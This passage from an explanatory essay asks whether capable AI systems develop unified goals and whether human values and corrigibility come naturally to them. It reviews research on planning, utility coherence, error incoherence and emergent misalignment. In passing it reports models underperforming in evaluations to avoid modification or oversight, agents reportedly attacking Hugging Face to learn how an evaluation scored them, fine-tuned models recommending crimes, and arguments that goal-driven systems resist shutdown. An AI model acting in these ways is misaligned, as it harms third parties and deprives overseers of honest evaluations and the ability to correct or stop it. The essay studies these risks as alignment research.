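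The result was weaker for rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme the larger models had stored at the end of the first line, and about 40% of the second lines then ended with the new rhyme. But the earlier words in those second lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the words of the original line did. They conclude that these models have piecemeal planning abilities, learned separately for tasks common in the training text, and no unified mechanism.

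Other work shows that such findings are easy to overstate. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the other models, because those models still drew the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Size doesn't explain the difference, since two of the other models were larger than Gemma-3-27B. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a similar contrast between a smaller Gemma model, which uses the line break, and a Llama model of about the same size.

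Some language models choose a word because of what it will lead to, which is planning on a very small scale. The target usually lasts for one line, and the purpose came from the request for a poem. This supports the idea that learning to predict leads a network to choose some of its steps based on their expected results. It provides little evidence of a general planner, and even less of one with a lasting goal.

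A shared workspace would be a better candidate for general machinery. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic borrow a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's processing is automatic, while a small set of contents is available to report, reason about and use for many purposes. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains their method. They measure the average causal effect of each pattern of activity in a model on its later outputs across many contexts, to identify the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts function as a workspace.

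If they are right, language models have at least one mechanism that many kinds of reasoning share, which counts against the view that a model is a large collection of separate skills. Plans and lasting goals could both use such a workspace. But a model could also use it for any task that someone else sets, so finding one doesn't tell us whether the model has goals of its own.

### Using abilities for a given goal

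Researchers can also study goal pursuit from outside, by testing how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal they give it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) compare what a model achieves on a task with what its separately tested abilities would allow. Suppose a model can estimate a parcel's weight accurately by weighing it several times and taking the average. When asked to load a van without exceeding a weight limit, it weighs each parcel only once, guesses, and fails. The comparison would show that the model had the ability it needed but didn't fully use it.

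Researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. If competence automatically brought full commitment to a goal, these models should have used all their abilities. But a low score could have other explanations. Arghal and colleagues mention studies in which models performed below their ability during evaluation, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. Such a model would score badly on the given goal because it was pursuing another one. A perfect score would only have shown that a model pursues what people ask for, as a good satellite navigation device does.

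### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals that nobody had given the models. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could account for the answers. Choices among three outcomes can form eight patterns. Two of these are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and fit no utility function, so a model that answered at random would fail the test on an average of a quarter of all triples. The more capable models gave more coherent answers, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in them.

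This is the most direct evidence that something like preferences strengthens with ability, and it fits the argument that coherence increases as systems improve. The usual criticism is that a model's answer can change with the order of the options, the wording of the question, or whether it may reply that it has no preference. Averaging over these variations doesn't always remove the problem. If a model picks whichever option comes first 80% of the time, then over both orders it picks each outcome half the time. A utility function fits that perfectly by giving the two outcomes equal value, although the model has shown only a habit of picking the first option.

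Prompt sensitivity could also hide preferences by adding noise, so it doesn't by itself explain why coherence increases with capability. But coherence could increase even if models don't want anything. A more capable model will give more consistent answers about which of two rivers is longer because it knows more about rivers. Similarly, human writing contains a lot of information about which outcomes people prefer, so a better model of that writing should rank outcomes more consistently. A stronger test for preferences would check whether a model's ranking stays the same when the questions are reworded, and whether it predicts what the model does when it can bring the outcomes about.

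### Are the mistakes consistent?

If capable models had goals of their own, we might expect their failures to form a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same task to a model many times, usually at least 30, and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias, while one that failed differently each time would have high variance.

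Suppose the right answer to a question is A. A model that always picks B has an error-incoherence of 0. Another model picks A 60% of the time and otherwise picks B, C or D equally often. Each answer is represented as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and its error is the squared distance from the right answer's list. A wrong answer has an error of 2, so the second model's average error is 0.8. Variance accounts for about 0.59 of that 0.8, so its error-incoherence is about 73%.

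Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their failures varied. On the science questions, Qwen3 models of all sizes became more incoherent at almost the same rate, though the larger ones made fewer mistakes.

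Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were considerably more incoherent, but about equally accurate. This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason longer because it is already confused. The researchers also found that a larger reasoning budget slightly reduces incoherence, which makes this explanation more likely.

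The effect of model size depends on the task. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of increasing size to imitate, step by step, a procedure that minimises a simple function. Variance made up more of the error in larger networks, even though their whole task was to act like an optimiser. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

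This is serious evidence against the expectation that more capable systems will pursue a single goal more consistently. If a general planner with a fixed goal had been directing these models, they should have reached the same outcome more reliably when given more time to act. Instead, their failures became more varied. Defenders of the simple-core argument have to explain this, either by saying that the models were still too shallow or by accepting that a capable system can lack a unified goal.

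However, the measure can miss purposeful behaviour. Suppose a model gives the right answer nine times out of ten and the same wrong answer the tenth time. Its error is 0.2, of which 0.18 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%. If the wrong answer were a harmful plan that the model carried out competently, the measure would still class it as mostly incoherent. In general, a model that gives one particular wrong answer a fraction *q* of the time, and is otherwise right, has an error-incoherence of 1 − *q*. It therefore seems more incoherent as it becomes more accurate, even if it only ever makes that one mistake.

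This arithmetic may explain some of the trend on the hardest questions, where the larger Qwen3 models improved fastest. It can't explain all the results, because on easy questions larger models improved and also became more coherent. The tests mostly used tasks with a known right answer, where a hidden goal may have little effect. They also used models from 2025, and it is unclear whether the trend continues in the far more capable models that companies have released since.

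### Developers now train for agency

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes how OpenAI agents spent several days in July attacking the AI company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how an evaluation scored them. This behaviour is hard to describe as a series of unrelated mistakes. It suggests that systems that answer test questions incoherently may still pursue an objective persistently in other settings, although the objective in this case concerned an evaluation that people had set.

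This kind of evidence can't establish the interesting form of the structure claim, because companies now deliberately train models to be agents. If such a model keeps working towards an objective, that shows networks can acquire persistence, but not whether a network would acquire it without being trained to, as its general ability grew. Hägele and colleagues think it wouldn't. In their view, language models aren't optimisers before reinforcement learning, and developers have to train them to act as optimisers. The evidence from small networks has the same limitation, since the Sokoban player learned from rewards for winning and the chess network learned from a search program.

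To separate what developers trained for from what arises by default, researchers would have to vary the training and keep everything else fixed. The simplest comparison is between a model trained only to predict text and the same model after training on tasks. Both would need the same tools, memory and instructions, or the tools alone might explain a difference. If the text predictor also pursued goals that outlasted its instructions, and larger versions did so more, that would support the structure claim. If such goals appeared only after training on long tasks, they would look like a product of that training.

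The kind of feedback may matter as much as the task. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model learning to predict text always receives the correct previous words, even if its own choice would have led to a dead end. Training therefore penalizes it little for failing to plan. A model that learns from its own attempts has to continue from its earlier choices, so it may face more pressure to plan. One could test this by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one to imitate finished solutions and the other through rewards for its own attempts. Probes and interventions like those in the Sokoban studies could then show whether only the second copy had developed a planner.

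Even a pure predictor isn't a clean baseline if its training text is full of stories about people with goals and, more recently, records of AI agents at work. Researchers could train another copy without some of that material. According to The Decoder, METR has asked for independent researchers investigating incidents to be able to search training data for similar ones, and says that experiments removing parts of the data would help show what causes a behaviour. Researchers could feasibly remove the records of AI agents, though not every trace of agency in human writing. Training without those records would at least show whether models had learned their persistence by reading about other models.

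## Are human values natural in the same way?

If training does produce systems with lasting goals, it matters a great deal whether people would want those goals. Yudkowsky expects that they won't. In a list published by MIRI, he argues that capability has a simple core but alignment does not, because contact with reality corrects false beliefs but not unintended goals.

Whether he is right depends on three separate questions: whether human values have a short description, whether a capable learner will represent them, and whether it will be motivated by them. The answers can differ, since language models learn English spelling even though it has no short description, and a con artist knows what his victims care about without caring about it himself.

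### Why skills get corrected and goals might not

Developers never fully understand their training data, and this harms a model's goals more than its skills. A model trained by mistake on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records still learns something useful. But if data meant to teach kindness also rewards flattery, the model may come to value something nobody intended.

Capable systems also repair their own skills. If a model has a habit of guessing that logarithms begin with a 2 and relies on that guess when designing a bridge, its calculations will be inconsistent, which gives it a reason to look for the mistake. Suppose the model has also picked up a desire to make users depend on it. It may notice this desire, but the desire doesn't make any calculation fail, and the model can judge it only by the values it already has. Similarly, people try to calm the adrenaline that makes them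 do badly in exams, but few regard their use of contraception as a fault to repair.

This argument shows that goals lack a kind of correction that skills receive, but not how far a system's initial goal will be from the intended one, or how much a small difference matters.

### Knowing values and pointing to them

Human values seem unlikely to have a short description. Evolution left people wanting food, company, fairness, novelty and much else, and nobody knows a formula that generates the list. Many alignment researchers add that the list is fragile. A very powerful AI that pursued everything on the list except novelty, for instance, might fill the future with copies of one pleasant experience.

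In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth answers that a complicated thing can still be a natural abstraction. In his example, a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about trees, but someone would still have to work out which molecules make up a tree. Many networks trained for prediction, by contrast, have a single neuron, or a single direction in their activity, that responds to trees, which Wentworth takes as a sign that "tree" is a natural abstraction. He suggests that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would come to represent human values in some simple, identifiable form.

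Wentworth has since said that the post blurred two claims. He endorses the first, that the things people value are natural abstractions, and is agnostic about the second, that "human values" is itself one. If only the first is true, an AI might have the concepts of a forest and a friend's health, and so understand most human wishes, without having a single concept that sums them up.

One rough test of whether a concept is a natural abstraction is whether people can grasp it from a few examples without a definition. Human values seem to pass this test, while genetic fitness doesn't. But people may grasp human values by consulting their own, which an AI can't do. Similarly, one critic points out that what counts as "easy to understand" depends on the judge's mind as well as on the world, and thinks that human values and corrigibility also depend heavily on the judge.

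Even if a system represents what people value, training still has to make the system pursue it. Someone who values a friend's health cares about the friend, and wouldn't be content with a reassuring picture of her. Training can score only what it can measure, such as camera images and human ratings. In item 19, Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to use such scores to make a system care about a particular thing in the world. Researchers call this the pointers problem. He argues that no test of a webcam's output can guarantee safety, because some disastrous worlds would produce the same output as safe ones. One respondent in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* agreed there is no principled method, but saw no great examples of failure either, and thought high confidence in failure was unjustified.

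Wentworth uses the term "alignment by default" for the possibility that training might point a system at human values without a principled method for doing so. In this scenario, a network first learns to predict the world and acquires a simple representation of human values. Developers then train it on feedback about what people want, and the easiest way for it to do well may be to use the representation it already has.

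The danger is that the feedback is only a stand-in for what people want. In item 20, Yudkowsky points out that human raters make systematic mistakes, so the concept that best predicts their ratings includes those mistakes. Wentworth therefore thinks the feedback has to be good enough to pick out human values but too noisy for the system to learn how the raters go wrong. He allows that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions.

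Description length gives some idea of whether a system would learn what people want or how raters behave. Suppose that ratings match what people want in 97% of cases, and that the other 3% follow a pattern that takes 300 bits to describe (these numbers are invented). A system that relies on its concept of what people want has to record which ratings are exceptions, which takes about 0.19 bits per rating. For 1,000 ratings that comes to 194 bits, so this is the shorter description. For 10,000 ratings it comes to 1,944 bits, and it becomes shorter to model the raters, mistakes included. If training favours short descriptions, more feedback of the same quality therefore makes the outcome worse. More accurate feedback would help, because the system could receive more ratings before modelling the raters became the shorter option. With mistakes in only 0.1% of ratings, the two descriptions would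 be equally long at about 26,000 ratings.

Assuming the network already represents human values, Wentworth put the chance that feedback would succeed in this way at 10–20%. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He most expected it to fail because developers would keep whichever systems looked aligned, and so select for looking aligned. Even on his view, a system is much more likely to represent human values than to be motivated by them.

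### Is it natural to accept correction?

An AI that let people correct it might not need to share their values. In item 24, Yudkowsky distinguishes two projects. One is to build an AI that wants what humanity would want after reflection, and that people could safely leave in charge of everything. He thinks this goal is too complicated to teach on the first try. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't want exactly what people want but still lets them change it or shut it down.

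Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility is unnatural for a system that selects actions by their outcomes. He writes in item 23 that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", and that the same is true of almost any other errand. Researchers at MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept being shut down without trying to cause the shutdown.

Yudkowsky compares training for corrigibility to teaching 222 + 222 = 555 to a system that has mastered arithmetic. Training might produce that answer on the examples it covers. But the same system works out that 222 + 221 is 443 and that twice 222 is 444, so the exception conflicts with the rest of its arithmetic. He expects such an exception to fail on problems far from the system's training.

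The comparison is apt if the system already has a goal that being shut down would frustrate. Resisting shutdown then fits the rest of its reasoning, as 444 fits the rest of arithmetic. If the system instead aims to do what its operators ask, accepting shutdown fits, and no exception is needed. So the analogy can't show that capable systems will pursue outcomes, because it assumes that they do. The DeepMind respondents reacted similarly. Item 23 was among those they agreed with most and item 24 among those they agreed with least, because they thought the difficulties of corrigible AI could be overcome, especially if developers can avoid building fully consequentialist systems.

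The alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further and argues that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction". He expects a roughly corrigible system to help its operators find its remaining flaws, so small errors would shrink over time, as errors in skills do. This would remove much of the asymmetry between skills and goals, but only for a system that starts inside the basin. A system that had instead learned to please its operators might hide the flaws they would most want to know about.

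### How exact do safe motives have to be?

In an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that an AI's motives have to be exactly right. He first contrasts training with evolution. Natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it, but language models learn from human text what honesty and helpfulness are long before their training ends. Carlsmith grants that an AI can know what these words mean and not care, but he thinks that having the concepts so early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

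He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that a slightly wrong goal for the long-term future would be disastrous if an AI pursued it hard enough. He thinks developers should avoid relying on such goals. They need AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, and those motives concern actions rather than outcomes. An AI that refuses to lie checks whether what it is about to say is a lie. It doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, and it will refuse to lie now even if that leads it to tell five lies later.

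Carlsmith thinks motives of this kind can tolerate mistakes. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. The second AI is unsafe only if the two concepts differ in a situation that it actually encounters and that matters. An image classifier can likewise be useful even though it misclassifies some doctored pictures that would fool no human. Recognising a cat requires a less exact concept than producing the most catlike image possible, because a search for the most catlike image will exploit any flaw in the concept.

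The weak point is that an AI with a job to do may search for flaws in schmonesty too. Suppose one plan in a thousand is dishonest but counts as schmonest. An AI that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan. One that considers 10,000 will almost certainly find at least one, and will choose it if it makes the most money. Carlsmith discusses this problem under the name "nearest unblocked neighbor", and points out that it would arise even for an AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty, since many harmful plans involve no lies. His answer is partly to limit which harmful options an AI has. So the more widely an AI searches and the more it can do, the more precise a safe motive needs to be.

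Carlsmith's optimism also depends on how well today's models carry good behaviour into new situations. He thought they did so fairly well, and that when they misbehaved, their goals were mostly ones that people could recognise. After he wrote, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how an evaluation was scoring them. Their goal was recognisable, but the attack is evidence against good behaviour carrying over well, since the goal outweighed whatever reluctance training had given them to break into another company's systems.

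### Narrow training with broad effects

In some experiments, a concept that a model already has starts to drive its behaviour after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

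In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on right answers did not. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They also report that another team got misaligned answers 40% of the time from models with 14 billion parameters, while 99% of the answers stayed coherent.

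Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect. A reward is only a number, so it carries far less information than a written example of bad advice. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

They found that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features that may each correspond to a concept. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

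Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components behind misalignment in three fine-tuned copies of a model with three billion parameters. They trained one copy on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The copies gave misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of prompts outside their training field. Haseeb and Tahir then ranked 368 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by how strongly each pushed the model toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers each copy gave to nine test prompts, before and after they replaced the output of some heads with that of the original model.

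| Training data | No heads replaced | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

These results suggest that the three copies became misaligned in similar ways. But all three datasets consist of bad advice, and a dataset's format can affect how much misalignment it causes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. This cut misalignment by about half on average.

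They also compared the directions in a network's activity that separate its misaligned answers from its aligned ones. In one model, the directions produced by medical and financial advice were very similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those produced by medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical copy's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.28%. If a single internal concept of badness caused every case, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

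### A concept of badness or a stock villain?

People draw two different conclusions from emergent misalignment. The hopeful one is that models have learned a compact concept of good and bad, which a little training can turn either way. A few thousand examples of insecure code are enough to make a model misaligned, and Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code then brought the rate of misaligned answers down to 0.1%. It would be surprising for such small, narrow datasets to shift so much behaviour at once if human values had no simple representation.

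On the other reading, the model has learned a stereotype from human writing. Wang and colleagues found several features that respond to sarcasm, satire and fan fiction, and strengthening the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o talk like a comically evil character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the sources of such features in four other models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. A model that behaves badly because villains do so in stories knows what people call evil, but it needn't have a concept that would identify kinds of harm no story describes.

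Li and colleagues reject both readings. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to their training data (the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73). Models instructed to act evil showed no such pattern on average, so Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch a model to an evil persona. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts. The average for models instructed to act evil combines a strong negative correlation in one model with a strong positive one in another. A persona could also be more active on prompts that resemble the training data, which would produce the same pattern.

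According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), narrow training instead erodes the alignment a model already had. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o with no safety training. But it does suggest caution in interpreting how easily 120 examples reversed the damage, since restoring a disposition that earlier training had built may be much easier than creating one.

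On balance, the evidence fits a family of stereotypes better than a single concept of good and bad. Models trained on different datasets misbehave in different ways: those trained on insecure code talk more about control, while those trained on bad advice tend to give users harmful advice. Still, a stereotype that a network already represents can come to dominate its behaviour after little training. This supports a link between representing something and acting on it, which alignment by default also requires. By the same reasoning, developers might be able to elicit a stereotype of a decent, helpful assistant. It could work well enough in familiar situations, where stories and ordinary decency agree, but fail in situations nobody has written about.

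### Could "what this agent wants" be short?

The concept of an agent might make human values easier to specify without making them simple. Suppose the parcel robot has to deliver a thousand parcels to ten rooms. Listing every destination takes about 3,300 bits, but the intended goal, "the room on its label", is a few words long and also covers parcels that nobody has sent yet. Similarly, if a learner has a concept of agents and what they want, "what this person wants" could be a short description, however complicated the person's wishes are. The DeepMind respondent who thought that "help this agent" looked like a fairly simple core may have had something like this in mind.

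People's wishes aren't directly observable, though. "What she wants" could mean what a person asks for, what she usually chooses, what she would approve if someone showed her the result, or what she would want if she thought about it for a year. The difficulty is that these meanings agree in most of the cases that training covers, and where they differ, human ratings favour whatever people approve of at the time. Description length isn't the obstacle, because selecting one of the four meanings takes only two bits.

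There may also be no single answer to what a person values. Her choice of breakfast reveals little about what she wants for her children, so many local wishes may summarise her behaviour better than one overall goal. An AI with a simple model of people might represent "what she wants" as one thing. As its understanding of people improved, that one thing could split into urges, habits, considered wishes and mistaken beliefs about her own wishes, and something would have to determine which of them the AI's goal now referred to.

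An AI can also change what people want, much as a robot whose goal is for parcels to be in the rooms on their labels could leave them all in the lobby and print new labels. The robot's developers could prevent this by tying its goal to the labels as the senders wrote them. Tying an AI's goal to people's earlier wishes works badly, because people often change their minds for good reasons, and the AI would resist the corrections that corrigibility is meant to allow. So the short description has to distinguish a person who has changed her mind from one whose mind the AI has changed, and nobody has yet shown that this distinction is natural.
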